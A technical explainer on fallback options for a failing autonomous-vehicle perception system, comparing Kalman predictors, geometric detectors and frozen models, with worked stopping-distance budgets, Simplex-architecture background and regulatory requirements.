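# Choosing a fallback for a failing perception system: simple estimators and frozen models

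## What a fallback replaces, and the terms needed

A driverless car's perception service turns data from cameras, radar and lidar into a list of surrounding objects with their positions, velocities and often classes, such as "car" or "pedestrian". Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The service recomputes the list many times a second, and the car acts on it. The primary is the learned model that normally produces the list, usually a large neural network that its makers update often. The fallback is the component whose output the car uses once the system judges the primary to have failed.

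As a fallback, engineers usually consider either a simple classical estimator, whose behaviour they fully understand, or a stored earlier version of the learned model that worked acceptably. Which one helps depends on what the system has lost in the failure.

### What the planner receives

The *Perception component reference implementation design* for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes a typical division of perception into three steps. Detection finds the position, shape and class of each object in one frame of sensor data. Tracking links detections across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. The tracker publishes its results ten times a second. Prediction projects each object's path, using the lanes on a stored map.

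The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, turns all this into a trajectory that is usually ten seconds long, in steps of 0.1 s. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, it needs the object list in order to stop before an obstacle, follow the vehicle ahead and brake for a pedestrian walking towards the path. It also receives cruder data, the lidar points that belong to obstacles, which it uses for emergency stops. By default, Autoware extracts those points with a conventional filter, so they can still be available if the neural detector fails.

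Commercial systems have become less modular, though at least one still produces an object list. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers that later stages use directly. A classical estimator can produce an object list but not embeddings, so a planner that depends on embeddings needs some other input before it can use such a fallback. Waymo has also replaced many small modules with a few large models, as its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains, so one failure may remove several functions that used to fail separately.

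A driverless car is travelling along a town street at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a cyclist ahead, when its primary perception system fails. A pedestrian is about to cross from behind one of the vans parked along the kerb, hidden from every sensor. The last good object list therefore includes the cyclist but not the pedestrian. The car travels 1.5 m between one tracker output and the next, and would cover 150 m in the ten seconds of its current plan.

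### Five ways the primary fails

A car loses different information depending on which sensor fails. According to Waymo, lidar supplies the geometry, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. The loss can also be hard to notice. Autoware offers a version of BEVFusion, a network that combines camera and lidar data, which keeps using the last image from each camera even when that image is old. The network still produces an object list by combining the old images with a current point cloud.

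The software may crash or produce its output too late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, attribute late outputs to the tools that run neural networks, because the tools' designers optimise the average response time and leave the worst case uncontrolled. Delays vary more when several networks share a processor. The example car travels 4.5 m during a 0.3 s delay, so the output is out of date when it arrives. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says "Milliseconds really matter" and gives the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car.

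A new release may be worse than the previous one. For example, it may be better on average but weaker on a kind of scene that the tests barely covered. Waymo tests each improved version in simulation and deploys it only after a safety review, which makes a bad release less likely but still possible. When a release is bad, the sensors and computer still work, and the previous model is still in storage.

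Some models keep adjusting themselves while the car drives to keep up with drift, the gradual change in the world or the sensors that makes a fixed model less accurate. Nobody supplies the correct answers on the road, so such a model often has to learn from its own outputs and can reinforce its own mistakes. There is no release date to show when the errors began, and a copy saved an hour earlier may already contain them.

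The last failure is the hardest to notice. The scene is unlike the model's training data ("out-of-distribution"), and the output is wrong but confident. A detector's confidence score comes from the same network as the detection, so a high score is weak evidence that the training data included anything similar. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, staged such scenes for a test car in a car park. They fixed a poster of a car to a box and set it in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network assigned it no vehicle class. The researchers also had a person lie down in the car's path, a posture absent from the training data. These few staged scenes don't show how often the problem arises in traffic.

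In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated the software, but within days three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California's regulator faulted the cars for "improperly recognizing" such lanes, so perception was at least part of the problem. Wilkins does not report how confident the software was in each case.

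### The candidates

A Kalman filter is an algorithm that estimates an object's state, typically its position and velocity, by alternating between two steps. It predicts the state from a model of how such objects move, then corrects the prediction with a measurement. It also tracks the uncertainty of its estimate throughout. When no trusted measurements arrive, only the prediction step can run, and the filter becomes a Kalman predictor, which engineers also call coasting. In the example, a Kalman predictor projects the cyclist's motion from the last estimated position and velocity, and the uncertainty grows at every step.

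A geometric detector finds obstacles from the shape of a point cloud, without learning. It typically removes the ground, groups neighbouring points and reports each group as an obstacle. Aslam and colleagues chose such a detector as their fallback, fitting rectangles to the clusters for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The case for using such a crude detector is that avoiding a collision requires knowing that an obstacle exists, but not what it is. The University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* makes this argument and adds that a network that couples detection with classification can miss an obstacle because it classifies it wrongly.

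A frozen model is an earlier version of the learned model that is no longer trained or adapted. The operator keeps it because it was the last version known to work acceptably, so it is also called last-known-good. It is the only candidate here whose output comes close to the primary's full output, including classes. However, it depends on nearly everything the primary depends on. If the lidar has died, a frozen model that relies on lidar fails along with the current one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both the primary and the fallback. An unfamiliar scene can also cause one, since two versions of a model usually share much of their training data.

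The term "Kalman fallback" can mean two different things, and people often use it without saying where the measurements come from. A Kalman filter that receives data from a second sensor or detector still gets new measurements of the street, while a Kalman predictor only extrapolates objects that the primary had already found. Autoware's tracker, which takes up to twelve streams of detections, can do both. If one stream stops, the tracker uses the others, including a lidar clustering stream that can start new tracks even though the tracker's settings ignore its size and orientation estimates. When a result fails to arrive, a timer still publishes the existing tracks, extrapolated to the present, but new tracks can start only from a detection.

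| Candidate | What it needs | The cyclist, already on the list | The pedestrian, who steps out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman predictor | The last trusted tracks | Extrapolated, with growing uncertainty | Absent |
| Kalman filter with a second source | Live measurements from that source | Followed | Followed, if the source detects the pedestrian |
| Geometric detector | A working lidar | Reported as an obstacle, with at most a rough class | Reported as an obstacle, if large and near enough |
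| Frozen model | The sensors and computer it was built for | Detected, with a class | Detected, unless the scene is unfamiliar to it too |

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that many publications on automated driving use the common terms for how a system behaves after a failure without defining them, and that others give overlapping definitions. The taxonomy's definitions start from the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For a combination of faults *f*, they set *o*(*f*) to 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function, to 0 if it is in a safe state but doesn't provide that function, and to −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ(*f*), with the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ of a system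 without faults.

- Fail-operational: *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ. The system carries on as well as before.
- Fail-degraded: *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ. It carries on safely, but less well.
- Fail-safe: *o*(*f*) = 0. It gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state.
- Fail-unsafe: *o*(*f*) = −1. It cannot maintain a safe state.

The example car is fail-degraded if it safely finishes its trip at reduced speed on coarser perception. The broader term graceful degradation covers any design that continues with reduced function after a failure. If the car gives up the trip, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop in a suitable place. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition is not necessarily safe. A car stopped in a live lane may still pose an unacceptable risk.

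Each label holds for one system and one combination of faults. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car that drives itself with no human ready to take over. Its main driving software can be fail-unsafe for some fault while the car as a whole is fail-safe, because a separate emergency system with its own obstacle detection stops the car along a path prepared in advance. A single uncovered combination of faults invalidates a label given to the whole system, so calling a car fail-operational means little without specifying the failures. Aslam and colleagues use the term for a design whose geometric fallback works without the most advanced perception. Under the stricter definitions, that design is fail-degraded at best.

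The scheme fits unfamiliar scenes less well. Stolte and colleagues assume distinct faults and a sufficient specification, which suits ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions. When a network misreads a scene that its training never covered, nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but still fall short, and Stolte and colleagues left extending the scheme to such cases for later work.

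### The Simplex architecture

The standard pattern for pairing a capable component with a simple one is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. According to Nesti and colleagues, its early uses were testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it ran, which is close to the problem of the bad release.

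*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting a list as an illustration. Bubble sort is slow but has a formal proof of correctness, while a fast, complicated program has none. The system runs the fast program under two restrictions: it may rearrange the items but may not add, delete or alter any, and it must finish before a timer expires. A quick pass then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

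A control command can rarely be checked so cleanly. Sha instead checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can still recover. If it would, the command goes through, whether or not it is correct. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The monitor is the component that makes this decision at run time, and it can also hand control back to the capable controller later. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the capable controller may be complex and adaptive, with no guarantee of its own.

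This arrangement is harder to apply to perception because the monitor cannot fully check the output. A program can confirm in one pass that a list is sorted, but a car cannot confirm that its list of detected objects is complete, because it has no correct list to compare it with. A perception monitor therefore misses some failures, and its coverage is the share of dangerous primary failures that it catches in time. Later work by Sha's group applies the pattern to obstacle detection under the name Perception Simplex, and *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends that work.

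A simple estimator is also closer to Sha's original idea than a frozen model is. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses control laws first developed for the older 747. Sha counts those laws as simple because engineers had used them for over 25 years and understood them well. The example is therefore only partly a precedent for keeping a proven older model in reserve. A frozen network may have a good service record, but its inner workings are still as hard to verify as the primary's.

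The Kalman predictor is simple enough, but it can violate another of Sha's conditions, that faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one. The predictor starts from the primary's last object list, so if the primary had already placed the cyclist in the wrong lane, the predictor will too.

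## Setting the requirement: what must still be perceived, and for how long

Before comparing fallbacks, an engineer should write down what the car must still do after the primary fails. If the requirement is to reproduce the full object list, only the frozen model comes close, so the engineer will select it before examining how it fails. Bringing the car to a stop takes much less perception, so a simpler fallback may be enough. A useful requirement specifies the manoeuvre, the outputs it needs, and the distance and time over which the fallback must supply them.

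### Choosing the manoeuvre

The car can brake to a stop in its lane, pull over to a safer place, or continue its trip slowly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) partly determines this choice for fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The vehicle must evaluate whether it can still perform the entire driving task. If a fault hardly affects its performance, it only has to respond safely, for example by lowering its top speed. If the failure prevents it from driving, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means slowing to a standstill in the safest place that the traffic and the road allow.

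Driving includes obeying signs and responding to police officers, road works and emergency vehicles. A fallback that detects only obstacles isn't enough to continue the trip, even slowly, unless another component supplies the other information. It may still be enough to stop the vehicle. Stopping in the lane needs the least perception, but it is not always the safest choice.

### Cutting down the list of outputs

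*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a reduced list of detector outputs that is sufficient for avoiding collisions. For each obstacle, the detector must give the distance, within a known margin of error, and a line on the road that the car can't cross without a collision. This line is the tangent, at the obstacle's nearest point, to a circle drawn around the car's sensor through that point. It is valid only until the next sensor frame arrives.

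Most of the usual object description, including class, is then unnecessary. An object's height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass under it, as it can with an overhead sign.

Errors in distance need more care because their direction matters. If the detector underestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car brakes earlier than necessary, but an overestimate may make every decision based on that distance unsafe. The requirement therefore needs a strict limit on overestimates, and the planner should always assume the largest permitted error.

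Bansal and colleagues also leave out any obstacle that is completely hidden behind a detected one. In their example, a car that avoids a low wall between opposing lanes also avoids the vehicles beyond it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the pedestrian behind the parked van in the town street, who can walk out into the road. A fallback for that street must detect new obstacles for as long as the car is moving.

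Velocity is not on the reduced list. Bansal and colleagues instead judge collision risk by comparing all the positions that the car and the obstacle could occupy before the car can stop. Without measuring velocity, the car must assume that the obstacle could move in any direction. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 8 m after 5.4 s, so the car would have to brake for many people who are only walking along the pavement. Measuring velocity removes most of these false alarms.

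Class and intent become useful when the car has to share the road for longer. Before pulling in behind a stationary vehicle, for example, the car should know whether that vehicle is parked or waiting in a queue.

| Manoeuvre | Existence and distance | Velocity | Class and intent | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Along and beside the path ahead | For anything moving near the path | Not needed | 2.9 to 5.4 s |
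| Pull over | Also beside and behind the car, and at the kerb | Also for traffic approaching from behind | Sometimes | About 15 s |
| Continue slowly | All around the car | For all road users | Needed, along with signs and traffic lights | Minutes |

### The time budget

The system needs time to detect the failure, time to switch to the fallback and time to complete the manoeuvre. The clock starts when the primary's output first becomes dangerous, which may be well before the monitor reacts. If *t*₁ is the detection delay, *t*₂ the switching delay, *v* the speed and *a* a constant deceleration, the total time *T* and distance *D* for a stop are:

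*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *v*/*a*

*D* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*²/(2*a*)

If the two delays add up to 0.4 s, the car covers 6 m at 15 m/s before it starts to brake.

| Deceleration | Total time | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s² | 6.65 s | 52.9 m |
| 3 m/s² | 5.4 s | 43.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 4.15 s | 34.1 m |
| 6 m/s² | 2.9 s | 24.75 m |

Two of these rates come from the EU regulation. Under it, manufacturers must aim to keep deceleration to 4 m/s² or less during a minimal risk manoeuvre, but harder braking is allowed after a severe failure. In normal driving, a vehicle whose passengers may stand or travel without seat belts must keep its acceleration in any horizontal direction to 2.4 m/s² and the rate of change of that acceleration to 5 m/s³. An emergency can justify exceeding both of these limits. Building up the braking at 5 m/s³ adds about 3.6 m to the stopping distance.

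The distance column also gives the range the fallback needs. A detector reliable only to 30 m can cover a stop at 6 m/s² but not one at 3 m/s², because the car would be relying on road the detector had not yet checked. The car must also be able to brake at the chosen rate then, and a wet or icy road may rule out 6 m/s².

The cyclist example shows why velocity matters. Suppose the cyclist is 20 m ahead and riding at 5 m/s, so the car is closing the gap at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks by 4 m during the delay. If the car then brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by another 16.7 m before the car slows to the cyclist's speed. The total is 20.7 m, slightly more than the 20 m available. At 6 m/s² the total is 12.3 m and the car stays clear. If the fallback reported the cyclist's distance but not the velocity, the planner would have to allow for a stationary cyclist. Even braking at 6 m/s² would then seem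 to need 24.75 m, and the planner might swerve when braking would have been enough.

Now suppose the road is clear when the primary fails, but one second later the pedestrian steps out, 35 m beyond the point where the failure began. If the car continues to brake at 3 m/s², it reaches the pedestrian at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). If the fallback detects the pedestrian and 0.2 s later the car increases its braking to 6 m/s², it stops about 5 m short. A car that braked at 6 m/s² from the start, without any perception, would also stop in time. Hard braking can therefore make up for missing perception on a short stop, but it increases the risk to passengers and to anyone following closely.

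If the car pulls over, the fallback must work for longer. Suppose the nearest free space at the kerb is 94 m away. The car might brake at 3 m/s² to 5 m/s, hold that speed for 50 m, and then brake to a halt. Including the delay, this takes 15.4 s, almost three times as long as the gentler stop in the lane. The car must also move sideways, so the fallback has to detect cyclists beside the car as well as ahead of it.

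Clearing a junction may add less time but more outputs. Suppose a junction 20 m wide begins 30 m ahead. A stop at 3 m/s² would leave the front of the car 13.5 m inside it, while a stop at 6 m/s² would end before it. To clear the junction, a car 5 m long must travel at least 55 m. This takes 6.2 s if the car holds its speed for the first 17.5 m and then brakes at 3 m/s². That is only 0.8 s longer than the stop in the lane, but the fallback must now report crossing traffic, and some component must still read the traffic lights. If the car is waiting inside the junction for a gap in the traffic, the time required has no fixed limit.

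Continuing slowly requires perception for much longer. At 5 m/s, a car takes 400 s to reach a depot 2 km away, so almost everything that matters to it on the way will appear after the failure.

For the gentler stop in the lane, an engineer could require the fallback to report, for 5.4 s after the primary's output becomes dangerous, every obstacle taller than a stated height that could enter the car's path within 43.5 m. The fallback would have to report ten times a second and never place an obstacle more than 0.5 m farther away than it really is. The permitted error adds to the range, so the detector must reach 44 m. The engineer must justify the chosen height, reporting rate and error limit, as well as the weather and light in which the requirement applies. A test can show that a candidate fails a requirement written this way.

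### When the system cannot simply stop

A car can usually stop by braking, but an aircraft still has to land. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a fallback for an air taxi descending onto a landing spot. If the main detector misses an obstacle that the aircraft could hit, the fallback interrupts the descent and makes the aircraft hover.

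The required outputs depend on the manoeuvre. Because the aircraft moves vertically, a line on the ground can't represent an obstacle, so the design uses a flat surface facing the aircraft. The fallback must also check whether the landing spot is clear. It compares the distance the lidar measures straight down with the distance expected from the aircraft's altitude. If the measured distance is shorter by more than a set threshold, something is on the spot.

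As with the car, the detection range must be at least as long as the stopping distance, which limits the speed of descent. In Bansal and colleagues' system, the control component continually reports the deceleration the aircraft can achieve in the current conditions. When conditions are good, this allows a faster descent than assuming a fixed worst case for braking. An engineer could apply the same idea to a car on a road that is sometimes wet.

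Hovering only delays landing, because the aircraft continues to use energy until it lands. The fallback therefore has to work until touchdown, including during any diversion to another landing spot, and the energy left in the battery limits how long that can take. An aeroplane that can't hover must either land or climb away when it is near the runway, and the fallback has to support whichever the crew or the control system selects.

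### What the standards and regulations require

ISO 26262, the malfunction standard, contains the closest counterpart to this time budget. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and respond within that interval. With the cyclist 20 m ahead, the interval is about 2 s, the time the car would take to reach the cyclist if it did nothing. To stop in time at 6 m/s², the car must start braking within about 1.2 s. The standard gives no universal figure, so engineers have to derive one for each hazard.

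When the primary misreads an unfamiliar scene, no fault has occurred to start that clock, so ISO 21448 applies instead. The EU regulation makes the same distinction, using "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for problems that occur without a fault, such as a missed detection. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards with guidance on safety-related AI in vehicles. None of the three prescribes a particular fallback or a fixed number of seconds, so the manufacturer has to argue that its own time budget is adequate.

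SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses "fallback" to mean a response rather than a component. After a failure, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, a human or the automated system either takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. A level 3 system may rely on a human who is ready to take over, but a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so its perception must keep working until the vehicle has stopped.

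Definitions of the minimal risk condition have become more modest. In January 2020 the British standards body, BSI, defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), it was a stable, stopped condition that serves to "reduce the risk of a crash". The new United Nations rules call it a mitigated risk condition.

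Those rules are not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved them in June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, and a global technical regulation. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July that starts a six-month period, after which Regulation No. 185 takes effect unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The countries that signed the agreement underlying the global technical regulation are expected to start their own procedures for adopting it, according to a US notice in the Federal Register.

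Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring in service. The minutes appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), part of an online index of vehicle regulations. A written degraded-mode requirement fits this approach well, because it gives the manufacturer something specific to argue for, which the assessor can then challenge.

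The proposed guidance for the UN rules leaves the choice of manoeuvre open. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway first, or drive to the nearest parking spot. These options need very different amounts of perception. Under another proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the duty to respond to faults covers any failure in the system's ability to drive. But the three kinds of problem it names are all warnings or faults, so it is unclear whether a confident misreading by a working network would count.

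In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including its definition and the manufacturer's duties after a vehicle reaches it. GlobalAutoRegs lists a first meeting on the next phase of the rules for 7 to 11 December 2026 and adoption of the guidance for March 2027. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU's 2022 regulation, partly to bring its definitions closer to the UN's, so an assessor should check the braking limits and definitions given here against the consolidated text.

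## The Kalman predictor as a fallback

The example car needs a correct picture of the street for 5.4 s to stop gently in its lane. A Kalman predictor can keep supplying a picture for that long, but whether it stays correct depends on what other road users do.

### Prediction, innovation and update

One copy of the filter handles an object's motion along the road, and a second handles its motion across the road. Each copy stores the object's estimated position *p* and velocity *v* in its direction, plus three numbers for their uncertainty: the position variance *P*ₚₚ, the velocity variance *P*ᵥᵥ and the covariance *P*ₚᵥ, which is positive when errors in position and velocity tend to have the same sign.

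Engineers call the usual motion model "constant velocity". Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019) point out in *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* that the name is loose, because the model also contains a random acceleration. This acceleration has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σₐ, and it stays constant for one time step of length *d* before taking a new, unrelated value.

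The prediction stage moves the object forward by one step and widens the uncertainty (the superscript minus marks a predicted value):

*p*⁻ = *p* + *d*·*v*

*v*⁻ = *v*

*P*ₚₚ⁻ = *P*ₚₚ + 2*d*·*P*ₚᵥ + *d*²·*P*ᵥᵥ + σₐ²·*d*⁴/4

*P*ₚᵥ⁻ = *P*ₚᵥ + *d*·*P*ᵥᵥ + σₐ²·*d*³/2

*P*ᵥᵥ⁻ = *P*ᵥᵥ + σₐ²·*d*²

A new measured position *z* then arrives, with error variance *R*. The innovation *e* is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and *S* is the variance that *e* should have if the model is right:

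*e* = *z* − *p*⁻

*S* = *P*ₚₚ⁻ + *R*

The update moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. Two gains, *K*ₚ = *P*ₚₚ⁻/*S* and *K*ᵥ = *P*ₚᵥ⁻/*S*, set how far:

*p* = *p*⁻ + *K*ₚ·*e*

*v* = *v*⁻ + *K*ᵥ·*e*

*P*ₚₚ = (1 − *K*ₚ)·*P*ₚₚ⁻

*P*ₚᵥ = (1 − *K*ₚ)·*P*ₚᵥ⁻

*P*ᵥᵥ = *P*ᵥᵥ⁻ − *K*ᵥ·*P*ₚᵥ⁻

If the prediction and the measurement both have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, *K*ₚ is ½ and the new position lies halfway between them. The update also corrects the velocity, although no sensor has measured it.

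The measured value *z* appears only in the lines for *p* and *v*. The variances depend on the chosen settings and on when measurements arrive, but not on how accurate earlier predictions were. With the same settings, a filter therefore computes the same uncertainty whether its motion model is good or poor.

### When the measurements stop

Without a measurement *z*, the filter has no innovation and cannot update. Most trackers then copy the predicted values forward as if they were updated ones. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "dummy update". The estimated track continues in a straight line at the object's last estimated velocity.

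Three errors add up in the predicted position after *n* steps, or a time *T* = *nd*. The initial position error stays as it was. The initial velocity error grows in proportion to *T*. Each random acceleration moves the object by *d*²/2 during its own step and changes the velocity by *d* times the acceleration for all the steps that follow. An acceleration in step *j* therefore shifts the final position by *d*²(*n* − *j* + ½) times its value. Since the accelerations are independent, their variances add, and summing the squares from *j* = 1 to *n* gives *d*⁴(*n*³/3 − *n*/12). The position variance after *n* steps is:

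*P*ₚₚ + 2*T*·*P*ₚᵥ + *T*²·*P*ᵥᵥ + σₐ²·*d*⁴(*n*³/3 − *n*/12)

Suppose the filter starts with standard deviations of 0.2 m in position and 0.3 m/s in velocity, with no correlation between them, and that σₐ = 1.5 m/s² and *d* = 0.2 s. The standard deviation in position grows to about 0.53 m after 1 s, 2.2 m after 3 s and 4.6 m after 5 s. By 5 s, the random accelerations account for almost 90% of the variance. Better tracking before the failure therefore helps little with predictions 5 s ahead, since even perfect knowledge of the starting position and velocity would only reduce the standard deviation from 4.6 to 4.3 m.

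An engineer has to tune σₐ again whenever the step length *d* changes, because for a fixed time *T* the last term of the formula is nearly proportional to *d*. If the engineer tunes σₐ at five steps a second and then runs the filter at ten, that term halves, and the standard deviation after 5 s falls from 4.6 to 3.4 m although nothing on the road has changed. The term shrinks because accelerations that change twice as often cancel each other out more.

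### A car ahead brakes

Suppose a car ahead is also travelling at 15 m/s, and its driver brakes at 6 m/s² just after the last trusted measurement. In 2 s the car covers 18 m, but the predictor estimates 30 m. The error is 12 m, more than nine times the predicted standard deviation.

| Time since the last measurement | Predicted standard deviation | Actual error | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
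| 1 s | 0.53 m | 3 m | 5.7 |
| 2 s | 1.26 m | 12 m | 9.5 |
| 3 s | 2.21 m | 26 m | 11.9 |
| 5 s | 4.59 m | 56 m | 12.3 |

If the model were right, an error of nine standard deviations would almost never happen, yet hard braking is common in town. The model fails because it draws a new acceleration every 0.2 s, so speeding up and slowing down mostly cancel out. A driver who brakes keeps braking, and to produce the same motion the model would have to draw −6 m/s², a value four standard deviations from its mean, ten times in a row.

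The error is also dangerous, because the predictor places the braking car farther away than it is. The sample requirement for the gentler stop allowed the distance to be overestimated by at most 0.5 m. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the error exceeds that limit after 0.41 s, even if the initial position and velocity estimates were exact.

Engineers can prove how long the Kalman predictor takes to run, how its variance grows, and that it is optimal when its assumptions hold. But unlike Sha's bubble sort, which is correct for any list, the predictor is right only if other drivers keep moving roughly as they were, and none of these proofs covers that assumption.

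Raising σₐ is a crude fix. An engineer would have to set it to about 5.4 m/s² to bring the 12 m error within three standard deviations, and the standard deviation after 5 s would then be nearly 16 m. The model would still describe the wrong kind of motion, in which acceleration changes at random five times a second.

### Covering the worst case

A reachable set avoids the assumption that accelerations average out. It contains every position that an object could occupy, given limits on its acceleration and speed. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) gives the calculation for a surrounding vehicle:

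*R*ᵢ = (*A*·*R*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *B*·*U*) ∩ *X*

*O*ᵢ = proj(*R*ᵢ) ⊕ *O*

Here *R*ᵢ is the set of possible states after *i* steps, *U* is the set of accelerations the vehicle can produce, and *X* is the set of allowed states, which limits the speed. The matrices *A* and *B* apply the motion model, and ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. The second line keeps only the positions and adds the vehicle's outline *O*, which gives the area the vehicle might cover. The calculation starts from the measured state, but for a fallback it should start from a small set around that state, because the last measurement has an error.

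Suppose the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After 2 s it is between 14.1 and 36 m beyond its last position, not allowing for the initial error. The true position, 18 m, lies inside that range. With the initial error allowed for, the range contains the car whatever its driver does, as long as the limits are correct.

The drawback is that the planner must act on the nearest edge of the set. The example car needs 43.5 m, including the delays, to stop gently at 3 m/s², so it must be at least 29.4 m behind the car ahead. If it is closer, it must brake harder, even if the other driver is only cruising. At 6 m/s², a gap of 10.7 m is enough.

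If the cyclist 20 m ahead is assumed to keep riding at 5 m/s, the planner concludes that braking at 6 m/s² leaves plenty of room. In the worst case, the cyclist brakes at 4 m/s² and stops within 3.1 m. The car then has 23.1 m to stop in but needs 24.75 m at 6 m/s², so the planner must brake at about 6.6 m/s² or steer away. Under this worst-case assumption, knowing the cyclist's velocity gives the car only 3.1 m more stopping room than treating the cyclist as stationary.

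Sideways motion is worse. If the cyclist can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction, the set of positions they could reach has a radius of 1 m after 1 s, 4 m after 2 s and 9 m after 3 s. At 2 s the set is 8 m across, which is wider than two ordinary traffic lanes.

Researchers have tried to make the sets smaller. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes all the space another car could occupy, then removes the parts where the car would be breaking a traffic rule, such as a ban on overtaking. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates a vehicle's control actions from its observed motion and includes only the positions similar actions could produce. Both methods let the planner be less cautious, but they reintroduce an assumption about driver behaviour. The first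 set excludes a driver who overtakes illegally, and the second may exclude one who brakes suddenly after cruising.

*Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) measures this trade-off by how often the actual future path stays inside the predicted set and by the set's area. An assessor should ask for both, since a set that covers the whole street would score perfectly on the first measure.

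### Errors in real traffic

Mercat and colleagues measured how quickly coasting becomes inaccurate on real roads, using vehicle tracks from two American motorways, the US-101 and the I-80. The filter received 3 s of each vehicle's positions at five per second, then ran its prediction step alone 25 times to cover the next 5 s. The researchers fitted the filter's noise settings to separate training data, so the test represents a well-tuned filter. They tested it on more than 1.5 million sequences, but many of these overlap, so there are fewer independent cases.

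| Time ahead | Root-mean-square error | Mean error | Misses beyond 2 m | Root-mean-square error with a learned motion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.75 m | 0.46 m | 2% | 0.68 m |
| 2 s | 1.81 m | 1.24 m | 20% | 1.54 m |
| 3 s | 3.16 m | 2.27 m | 44% | 2.72 m |
| 4 s | 4.80 m | 3.53 m | 61% | 4.20 m |
| 5 s | 6.70 m | 4.99 m | 71% | 5.95 m |

The mean error at 1 s is only 61% of the root-mean-square error. If the errors followed a single Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the ratio would be at least 80%. A minority of predictions must therefore be much worse than the rest, although some of the large errors come from faults in the recorded tracks.

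Mercat and colleagues found that the filter's average predicted covariance matched the actual errors well at 1, 3 and 5 s. They add that this doesn't prove that each individual prediction had the right uncertainty. This matters for safety because a filter can be well calibrated over a million vehicles, most of them cruising, and still be badly overconfident about the few that brake hard.

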